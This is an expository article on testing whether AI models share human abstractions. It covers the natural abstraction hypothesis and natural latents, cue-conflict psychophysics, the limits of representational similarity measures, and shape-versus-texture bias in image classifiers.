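# Testing whether AI models share human abstractions with cue-conflict experiments

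## The question and the experimental method

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide range of learning systems converge on the same abstractions, including those people use. It comes from AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. An abstraction here is a compact summary of a situation that keeps what matters for prediction or action and drops the rest. For example, "heavy traffic" summarizes the positions and speeds of several hundred cars. Cue-conflict experiments, a much older method from the psychology of perception, are one way to test the hypothesis on particular concepts. The experimenter builds an item in which two signs, or cues, of a category or quantity disagree, such as a picture with the outline of one animal and the surface pattern of another. A person or an AI model then judges the item, and the experimenter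 records which cue the judgment follows and by how much.

### Three claims about the world and its observers

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of cognitive system, including machines, learn and use roughly the same summaries.

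A gear illustrates the first claim. It contains countless moving atoms, but to predict how the gearbox will behave, you need only the gear's angle of rotation. Noise and chaos erase information about the other details before it reaches anything far away. In a box of bouncing balls, even a tiny uncertainty about the balls' positions grows with every collision, until the only useful facts left about the earlier state are those that don't change, such as the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

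Wentworth hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and report them in a standard form. A cue-conflict experiment starts from a concept people already have and only checks whether a model responds to the same evidence for it as people do. The results therefore provide evidence about convergence, with people as one of the systems compared, but almost none about abstractability.

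Alignment researchers care whether AI models share human abstractions because people state their goals in terms of them. Someone who asks an AI system to protect a forest means trees, not a configuration of particles, and the request works only if the system has a concept that picks out the same things. Oversight also requires shared concepts, since a supervisor who checks for "harm" or "deception" needs those words to correspond to something in the system. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) described the consequences for alignment strategy in *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's program. If AI systems share human concepts by default, researchers who inspect a network can expect to find simple representations of those concepts, and in the luckiest case much of alignment reduces to pointing the system at the right one. If the systems don't share them, more of the work has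 to go into making them use human concepts.

### Natural latents

"Compact summary" is too loose a term for a theorem. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a stricter definition using latent variables, which are quantities that an observer infers instead of observing directly. The introductory essay *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that even an ordinary ball is latent in this sense, because the eyes receive patches of light and the mind infers the ball from them.

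Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, and let Λ be a summary of the system. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that the parts are independent given the summary Λ, so anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to recover Λ. Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell relax redundancy to H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing part Xᵢ, and ε is small.

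Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature reading, and two well-separated chunks have nothing else in common. The bias of a loaded die mediates between single rolls, but one roll gives little information about it, so redundancy fails. If a thousand rolls are split into two batches of five hundred, each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, which then comes close to meeting both conditions. Whether a summary counts as natural therefore depends partly on how one divides the system into parts.

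A theorem about translation justifies the word "natural". Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a summary that satisfies mediation. Alice can be certain that her summary is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is sufficient because X₁ and X₂ then each reveal her summary, which makes it something they share, and Bob's summary has to account for everything they share. It is necessary because Bob's summary may be a copy of X₁, which trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. Alice can then recover her summary from Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

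When the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee still holds approximately. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether the majority were heads or tails, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a single fair toss. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

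Bob's copy of X₁ also shows a limit of the result. An observer who stored raw data without summarizing it would still satisfy the theorem, because a full record of one chunk of gas determines the temperature. The theorem guarantees that someone could in principle extract the information from Bob's summary, but not that Bob uses that information. Wentworth and Lorell do expect systems to use natural latents, though their argument for this is informal. A system with limited bandwidth should favor the smallest summary that still connects its observations, and a system that has to cope with the loss of any single input should track what all the inputs agree on.

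### Does the abstraction depend on the observer?

The standing objection is that observers converge on the same abstractions because they are alike, and that the world has little to do with it. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues this and lists four things that would have to match: sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera forms no concept of blue, and someone who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one. The essay illustrates constraints and goals with a toy game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, in which the player scores by turning the top half black and the bottom half white. A program with ample memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares and never represent "top half", whereas a program under pressure to be short will represent it. If the goal is instead to make the outer rim white and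 the inner square black, the useful concepts become "rim" and "middle". The essay concludes that adding all four conditions to the hypothesis brings it uncomfortably close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

In the discussion under the essay, one commenter concedes the point about surroundings but contests the others. The commenter argues that different sensors raise the level of capability needed for convergence but do not prevent it. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful human concepts as science advanced. On constraints and goals, the commenter accepts that the hypothesis would be wrong if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge. The commenter expects convergence because reasoning about every particle takes far too much computation, while a simpler summary that misfits the world gives wrong predictions.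 Reasoning that is correct and takes little computation has to use the natural abstractions. Another commenter makes a similar point by putting both players of the grid game on one board, where each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) put to Wentworth directly the objection that abstractions depend on the observer. Soto's example was gas pressure, which seems useful only to someone who cares about gases in bulk. Wentworth answered that pressure is useful even to someone who cares about a single particle, because chaos makes pressure, volume and temperature the only practical basis for predicting its position. Soto still held that abstractions depend on the observer in principle, and saw the practical question as how much different observers' abstractions converge.

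The reply is convincing for gases but less so for the concepts an overseer would care about, because nobody has derived "chair" or "harm" from the way chaos wipes out detail. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute with present-day models, since a defender can always say that a model lacking some human concept is too narrow to need it. One prediction does apply to narrow systems. As Chan and colleagues explain, the natural abstractions should form a roughly discrete set. One system may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but different systems should not track every possible blend of the two.

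Agreement between a model and a person needs to be interpreted as carefully as disagreement. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit (2026) proposes a weaker claim, modeled on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to move fast through water, but that shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look entirely different. Whether concepts converge may similarly depend on architecture, data and training. Current models learned much of what they know from photographs people took and text people wrote, so a match between such a model and a person is good evidence that similar pressures produce similar concepts, but much weaker evidence that the concept is a feature of the world itself.

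### Cues, conflicts and weights

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how judgments depend on the physical properties of a stimulus. The experimenter varies the stimulus in controlled steps, collects many judgments at each step, and infers the rule that relates the judgments to the stimulus. The procedure doesn't require access to the observer's internal workings, so it transfers easily from people to models.

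Consider a shopper deciding whether an avocado is ripe. Dark skin and soft flesh are both cues, properties of a stimulus that carry information about a category or quantity. Suppose an experimenter makes replica avocados whose darkness and softness each run from 0 to 10, on scales chosen so that an ordinary fruit scores about the same on both. The experimenter fixes darkness at 5, hands over replicas of every softness many times, and asks "ripe or unripe?" A plot of the share of "ripe" answers against softness is a psychometric curve. It usually has an S shape, close to zero for hard fruit and close to one for soft fruit, with a steep stretch between. A common formula for it is

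P("ripe") = Φ((s − μ) / σ)

where s is the softness and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The midpoint μ is the softness at which the shopper answers "ripe" half the time. The spread σ reflects how finely the shopper tells degrees of softness apart, and a small σ gives a steep curve.

A cue conflict is a stimulus in which two cues point to different answers, here a dark fruit that is still firm. The experimenter sets darkness to 7 and repeats the whole series. If the shopper ignores color, the curve stays where it was. If color counts, the curve slides toward firmer fruit, because dark skin makes up for missing softness. Say the midpoint moves from 5 to 4. Two steps of darkness have then offset one step of softness, so a step of softness must count for twice as much. With weights that add up to one, the shopper's rule is

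estimated ripeness = ⅓ × darkness + ⅔ × softness

and both borderline fruits, the one at (5, 5) and the one at (7, 4), come out at 5. These fractions are cue weights: a cue's weight is how far the judgment moves when that cue moves and the others stay fixed. Weights need not be constant. In a dim kitchen, color is harder to judge and a sensible shopper leans more on touch, and there is a formula for how far an ideal judge would shift.

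In the mathematics of natural latents, ripeness is roughly a natural latent over an avocado's color and feel, since either one gives a fair estimate of it. A conflict stimulus breaks this redundancy, so the estimate from color, f₁(X₁), no longer equals the estimate from feel, f₂(X₂). Ordinary experience contains few such fruit or none, so two observers can agree in all their predictions about real avocados and still disagree about a dark, firm replica. The translation theorem guarantees nothing in that case. Conflict stimuli therefore reveal differences that don't show up with ordinary examples, but some of those differences may only be different guesses about an object neither observer has met before.

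### Containing, using and combining information

A fruit-sorting machine with a camera and a pressure-sensitive gripper contains information about softness if researchers can read softness from its internal states, which they usually check by training a small classifier, called a probe, on those states. The machine uses that information if changing only the softness of a fruit changes how it sorts the fruit. Its combination rule is how it weighs softness against color, including how those weights change when one cue becomes noisy.

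A machine can match the shopper on one of these counts but not the next. It might register grip pressure but sort by color alone, or it might use both cues with the shopper's weights reversed. On ordinary avocados, where the cues agree, either machine would score about as well as the shopper, so accuracy cannot distinguish the machines from the shopper. Wentworth's convergence claim is about summaries that systems "learn and use", and a successful probe is evidence only of learning.

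*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) documents a case of this gap in ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers compared the rules that people and AI models gave as well as the grids they produced. People relied on the concept the puzzle was meant to test much more often than models did. The models' rules often referred to individual cells, rows or columns, where a more general rule would have referred to objects, but such rules can still produce a correct grid. Models also sometimes gave the intended rule and then failed to apply it correctly. Whether a grid is correct therefore doesn't reliably show whether the solver found the intended concept. Stated rules are also imperfect evidence,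 because a solver may not have used the rule it reports. Experiments that change one cue at a time avoid that difficulty because researchers infer the rule from the answers themselves.

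## What representational similarity measures show and what they miss

Much of the research on whether models and people share concepts compares how the two organize a large set of stimuli, without testing which cue determines any one answer. When a neural network processes a photograph, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, which is the layer's representation of that photograph. Researchers record these lists for many photographs, and for people they use brain recordings or judgments of how alike two things look. Representational similarity is how much two systems agree on which stimuli are close together and which are far apart.

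Representational similarity measures cover far more than a cue-conflict experiment, which varies only the one or two cues the experimenter thought of. They also need no behavioral task. People can watch pictures passively while electrodes record their brain activity, and researchers can compare a network that handles only text with one that handles only images. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks of varied design and found some that recur across architectures and training objectives. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, reduced the similarity structure of 162 vision models to a small set of dimensions and counted how often each one reappeared. Models with more of the recurring dimensions better predicted both human similarity judgments and activity in macaque inferior temporal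 cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts recurring dimensions of this kind, which researchers could not have surveyed by varying one cue at a time.

### Three ways to compute a similarity score

One network may represent an image with 768 numbers and another with 1,024, in no matching order, so the individual numbers can't be compared directly. The usual measures instead take the relations among stimuli within each system and compare those relations across systems. Suppose the same n stimuli go through systems X and Y, and let xᵢ and yᵢ be the resulting lists of numbers for stimulus i. The definitions below follow *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

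Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. The researcher computes a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli in X, for instance one minus the correlation between xᵢ and xⱼ, and does the same in Y. Each system now has a matrix of dissimilarities, D, with n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries. The researcher ranks the entries in each matrix from smallest to largest and correlates the two sets of ranks:

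RSA(X, Y) = corr(rank(D_X), rank(D_Y))

A score of 1 means that both systems put all the pairs in the same order.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting from each number its average over all stimuli. For each pair of stimuli, the researcher then multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the products. The total, Kᵢⱼ, is large when stimuli i and j depart from the average in the same direction. With Lᵢⱼ as the same total for system Y,

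CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all i and j. The score lies between 0 and 1, and because it uses the sizes of the totals and not their ranks, stimuli far from the average count most. This is the linear version. Others replace the sum of products with a different similarity function, such as one that fades quickly with distance and so emphasizes close pairs.

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) ignores everything except close pairs. For each stimulus, the researcher lists the k nearest other stimuli in X, N_X(i), and the k nearest in Y, N_Y(i), and then averages the share that appears in both lists:

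mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the two systems share six of a beagle photograph's neighbors, the photograph contributes 0.6. The distances to those neighbors don't affect the score.

### Identical distances, opposite answers

Suppose that shape and texture are each a single number and that four stimuli have the values (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so the two cues always agree. One system encodes only shape and another only texture. Both systems have the same distance matrix, in which the first stimulus is at distance 1 from the second, 2 from the third and 3 from the fourth. RSA, CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap with k = 2 therefore all equal 1.

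If both systems answer "cat" for values below 2.5 and "dog" for values above, they agree on all four stimuli. But on an item with shape 1 and texture 4, the shape reader answers "cat" and the texture reader answers "dog".

Adding that item to the comparison lowers the RSA score from 1 to −0.13. The shape reader places it at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the original four stimuli, and the texture reader at 3, 2, 1 and 0. The perfect score therefore depended on the choice of stimuli. Ordinary photographs resemble the original four because an object with a cat's outline nearly always has a cat's fur.

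Better stimuli do not help similarity measures if two systems differ only in how they use their representations. Suppose both systems store shape and texture as two coordinates. The distances between stimuli then match for every stimulus, including the conflict item. If one system's last step uses the shape coordinate and the other's uses texture, they still give opposite answers on the conflict item. A partial remedy is to decode a decision from each representation and correlate the decisions image by image, which Wei and colleagues call decision variable correlation. This method narrows the comparison to task-relevant information, but the researchers supply the decoder, and the system's own last step may work differently.

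Scores can also be too low. Suppose two systems both use shape and texture, which vary independently and with equal variance across the stimuli. One system multiplies shape by 3 and leaves texture unchanged, while the other multiplies texture by 3 and leaves shape unchanged. The systems' shape values correlate perfectly, and so do their texture values, but linear CKA is only 0.22. The systems do differ, but the score alone doesn't show that they share both dimensions and differ in how they weight them.

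Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, looked directly for dimensions that models and people share. They asked several vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. From each model's ratings they built an eight-dimensional map in which similar rocks lie close together. They then rotated and stretched the map to fit one made from human ratings, and correlated the two along each dimension. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the correlations were about 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red-green hue. With a ten-dimensional map, GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so its ratings did contain the color information, but spread over more dimensions. For ResNet-50, a classifier trained only on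 images, the correlation for hue was 0.009.

The maps also helped predict behavior. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten geological categories. A standard model of category learning predicted their answers better from GPT-4o's map than from the map based on human ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's map is a less noisy version of human perceptual structure, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. But their alignment procedure stretches each dimension to fit, so the correlations are evidence that models and people share dimensions but don't show whether both give those dimensions the same weights.

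### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after recalibration

The best-known claim based on these measures is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. As evidence, they showed that similarity scores between vision models and language models rose with the models' capability. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) summarizes the reasoning as the idea that only one geometry is compatible with a dense enough sampling of reality.

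Gröger and colleagues found two reasons why similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. The first is width, the count of numbers in each representation. When width is large relative to the number of stimuli, two sets of random representations will be somewhat similar by chance. For independent, standardized representations of n stimuli with widths d_X and d_Y, the expected sum of squared covariances between them is d_X × d_Y / (n − 1), so the chance level of CKA grows with width. The chance level of nearest-neighbor overlap does not depend on width. It is k / (n − 1) for k neighbors, or about 1% for ten neighbors among 1,024 stimuli.

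Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

The correction is to shuffle the data. The researcher randomly reassigns captions to images, which destroys any real correspondence, and recomputes the score. After hundreds of shuffles, the researcher takes the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescales the real score s:

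calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. To correct for depth, the researcher repeats the whole search for the best pair of layers on every shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their accompanying text from Wikipedia. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a measure that rotates one representation onto the other and records the remaining mismatch, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbor overlap. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other and not on overall geometry, and call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 still leaves room for some trend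 in overall geometry, but the raw scores greatly exaggerated it.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbor overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical degrees of similarity. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that compares only which items are linked. It uses each system's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all the stimuli into one network with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both systems' trees. After calibration, all 204 pairings scored above chance on this measure, and scores generally rose with model size.

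They then added a requirement that the two systems agree on the length of each shared link or the distance to each shared neighbor. Each shared relation counts for

w = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two systems, on a common scale, and τ here sets the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, a relation that is 10% longer in one system than in the other counts for about 0.39. At that setting, the average local score kept 39.2% of its value and the global score 34.9%. At 0.01, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Any stricter rule lowers the scores, so the drop alone means little. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened, at both scales.

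The evidence for global convergence is weaker than the evidence against convergence of distances. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half the tree. The local and global measures therefore overlap by construction, which probably explains part of the high correlation between them (0.968). Neither paper finds robust convergence on distances, and distances matter for cue weights. If one system gives texture slightly more weight than another, most items can have the same neighbors in both systems even though the distances between items differ.

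The remaining agreement is substantial. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment in which an algorithm matched a vision model's categories to a language model's using only the relations within each model, with no labeled pairs. It classified images into ten categories with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp accept that such correspondence is real but reject the inference that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The shared structure might instead come from the training methods, the way human brains process information, or the environments people live in on Earth, and a similarity score is the same in each case.

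### What a high score can consist of

A single number summarizes agreement over thousands of pairs, and that agreement may come from something other than the concept of interest. In a set of 50 dog photographs and 50 car photographs, about half of the 4,950 pairs join a dog to a car. Two networks that both place dogs far from cars will get a high score, even if they place completely different dogs close together. *Dogs aren’t Cars* makes this criticism of CKA. When stimuli span many categories, agreement on the categories outweighs agreement on individual images, and the score mostly reflects that both networks can do the task. Among the vision models in that study, those with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA similarity to each other.

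The Brain-Score benchmark ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behavior in object recognition. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined one of its datasets of recordings from inferior temporal cortex and found that a good part of the networks' predictive success came from the image backgrounds rather than the objects.

Texture may account for even more of the match between networks and brains. Networks predict responses throughout the visual system well, and *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes this to texture. Many researchers have taken the match as evidence that networks and brains recognize objects by the same computations. The paper disputes this interpretation and points out that making a network better at recognizing objects does not reliably make it better at predicting neural responses.

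An earlier experiment supports the same idea. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) used EEG to record the brain activity of 57 people who viewed 200 photographs for a tenth of a second each. The participants also saw versions of the photographs that kept only the texture or only the object. The researchers then used five kinds of network's representations of the images to predict the brain responses. Representations of the texture-only versions predicted responses to the original photographs almost as well as representations of the photographs themselves, although nobody could recognize an object in the textures.

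Scalp recordings are coarse and may miss finer information about form. Loke and colleagues also generated their textures with an image-recognition network, so the textures may preserve the statistics that such networks respond to. Even so, the result is close to a real-life version of the four-stimulus example. Texture and form go together in an intact photograph, so a high score doesn't show which one the two systems share. People rely mainly on shape when shape and texture conflict, so a match in texture between networks and brain signals is weak evidence of how a network or a person would name a conflict image.

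Mineault writes that measures such as RSA are also biased toward dimensions along which stimuli vary a lot. Networks have many dimensions that each account for little variation, and these barely affect the measures. A small shared core can therefore coexist with many dimensions found in only one model. Mineault reports that Muzellec and Kar found it harder to predict network activity from brain activity than the reverse, which suggests that networks represent features that brains do not. Networks still explain only about half the variation in the responses of inferior temporal neurons, a figure that has hardly changed in ten years.

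### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often allow for differences in weight by fitting each model to human data before scoring it. They use a linear transformation that rescales and mixes the model's dimensions to best predict people's judgments, then test the result on new images. This fixes the problem of the two systems that scored 0.22, but it creates another, which Avitan and Golan (2025) measured in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*.

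Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices from a dataset in which people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. A fitted model does the same by finding the most similar pair and rejecting the third image. The researchers then used each fitted model to generate artificial choices, with enough randomness to match the human ones. (A person's choice agrees with the majority of other people's about 68% of the time.) Finally, they fitted all 20 models from scratch to the artificial choices. If the method works, the model that generated the choices should predict them best.

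Avitan and Golan ran 600 such simulations for each dataset size. The method identified the correct model much more often than the 5% expected by chance, and it improved with more data. But its accuracy leveled off below 80%, even with millions of choices, so in more than a fifth of the simulations a different model predicted the choices better than the one that had produced them. The mistakes systematically favored some models over others. They trace these mistakes mainly to the fitting, which changes the distances within a model's representation, and to differences in how many dimensions the fitted representations effectively use.

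Real experiments are harder than these simulations because none of the candidate models produced the human choices. A large difference in score between two models may still be informative, but a small one is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model has the more human representation. Comparing models without fitting them avoids the confusion but penalizes a model that has the right dimensions in the wrong proportions. Fitting is especially unhelpful for questions about cue weights because it adjusts those weights.

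Manipulating the stimulus can distinguish models that score equally well, which is also the logic of a cue-conflict experiment. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that appeared to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used the models to synthesize series of images meant to control the firing of neurons precisely, and showed them to monkeys while recording neural activity. The models performed differently on this test.

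### Shared structure, different decisions

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared both similarity structure and decisions. The study tested more than 200 pretrained networks, macaques, US adults and children, and Tsimane people, an Indigenous group from the Bolivian Amazon. In the match-to-sample tasks, the participant saw one image and chose which of several others went with it. The three versions, in order of increasing abstraction, required matching by visual and semantic similarity, by the regularity of geometric shapes, and by relations between items.

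As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices both diverged further from those of adult humans. Yet RSA showed that the networks' internal structure resembled that of every human group. Li and colleagues interpret this resemblance as a sign that the networks' and humans' cognitive strategies overlap, with the networks at an earlier point on a continuum that leads to human abstraction. The similarity scores alone don't support such a strong claim, because two systems with the same distances can follow different strategies, as the shape reader and the texture reader do. The diverging choices are direct evidence that the networks' strategies differed from humans' in some way. A more cautious interpretation is that the networks had much of the information people use but used it differently.

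The results also depended on the networks' design and training. A companion abstract, *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), reports that larger models sometimes did better on geometric and relational matching, but size could reduce their agreement with people on semantic structure. This suggests that models don't acquire all human abstractions simply by becoming more capable.

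The concepts themselves may explain part of the difference. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, discusses evidence that monkeys can learn many visual categories, including animate versus inanimate, and extend them to new pictures, but fail with categories defined by human culture. In this respect, monkeys are more like networks trained only on images than like people. This pattern fits a restricted form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which very different learners converge on the distinction between animals and objects because it is visible in the world, but can learn categories that depend on human customs only through language or instruction.

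## Choosing between shape and texture

A network can recognize a cat by its outline or by its fur, and neither accuracy nor a similarity score shows which it uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated these cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People nearly always named the shape, while four widely used image classifiers usually named the texture.

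### The cat with elephant skin

The classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image and combine the results layer by layer. They had trained on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. CNNs could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shapes, but they did badly on sketches, which have shape and no texture. These results didn't fit many researchers' assumption that the early layers detect edges, later layers assemble the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognize whole objects by shape.

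Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by filling objects' outlines with black or by keeping only their edges. The networks' accuracy fell well below people's. But the networks had never seen a silhouette or a line drawing in training, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. A conflict image reduces this problem because it keeps both cues and looks more like a photograph.

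To make the conflict images, the researchers collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. Both sets covered the same 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle, clock and truck. An elephant texture was a patch of skin, and a bottle texture showed many bottles crowded together. All four networks classified all of these pictures correctly, so a network's answer to a conflict image could not be the result of failing to recognize one of the original pictures.

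The researchers then combined the pictures by style transfer, which gradually alters an image until its layout matches one picture and its local patterns match another, as measured by an image-recognition network. They made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. The two categories were the same in 80 of these images and conflicted in the other 1,200.

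Ten people judged the full set in 47 minutes. On each trial the image appeared for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise replaced it, and the participant had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The noise limits how much further the brain can process the image, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process it in a single pass. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and asked only for a subjective impression. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories onto the same 16, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

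The score they computed is the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape category and N_texture is the number that match the texture category. Suppose a network judges 20 conflict images and names the shape for 6, the texture for 10 and some third category for 4. Its shape bias is 6 / (6 + 10), or 37.5%. The four other answers drop out of the calculation.

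People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned a 64% probability to "Indian elephant".

Control experiments ruled out that people had merely interpreted the task differently. A new group told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the first group had. Another group was told to ignore shape and name the texture, yet its shape bias fell only to about 70%. In another control, the researchers cut textures to the outline of a different object instead of using style transfer. People still favored shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the size of the gap depends partly on how the conflicting images are made.

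### Changing the training images

Geirhos and colleagues traced the networks' preference to their training data. They made a new version of ImageNet, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that an object's surface carried almost no information about its category. To check this, they trained a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and could not relate distant parts of the image. Its top five guesses included the right category 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, where local patterns alone are often enough to identify the category, but only 10% of the time on Stylized-ImageNet.

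A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary images. The researchers used different style-transfer algorithms for the training and test images, so the network had not just learned one algorithm's quirks. Shape information also helped with ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of images, and then again on ordinary ImageNet, classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

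These results count against a simple version of the convergence claim, in which any network that learns to recognize cats learns to recognize them the way people do. Both cues help classify ordinary photographs, and the networks learned the one that was easier to extract. The results fit Kulveit's weaker claim better, because the same network design favored shape once its training data required it.

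"Shape bias" also has to be defined relative to a rival cue. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had earlier tested shape against color. The researchers gave a CNN a probe image, an image that matched it in shape, and an image that matched it in color, then checked which match was closer to the probe in the network's representation. The shape match was closer 68% of the time on one set of images and 97% on another. CNNs of this kind can therefore favor shape over color and still favor texture over shape.

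### Larger models and other kinds of training

The 2018 scores come from older networks. Vision transformers, a later design, divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, so distant parts of an outline can interact from the first layer. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained a very large vision transformer on about 4 billion images, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet. One version reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest of any vision model that they knew of. Because the model differed from ResNet-50 in design, size and training data, the score doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

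Comparisons within families of models suggest that larger models do not necessarily favor shape more. A CLIP model contains an image network and a text network, trained together to give a photograph and its caption similar representations. It classifies an image by finding the category name whose representation is closest to the image's. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models lean more toward shape than models with other training, but that a larger CLIP model had a shape bias of 54%, compared with 63% for a smaller one trained on the same data. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found a similar reversal in another family. The shape bias was about 66% for a model with 5 billion parameters and 58% for one with 8 billion, even though the larger model recognized slightly more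 of the images.

Training with captions doesn't guarantee a preference for shape either. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, a widely used CLIP model with a vision transformer had a shape bias of about 60%, but one built on ResNet-50, a CNN, had a shape bias of about 21%, no higher than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone. But *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* reports a substantial shape bias for CLIP models with CNNs, so the effect of captions on CNNs remains unsettled.

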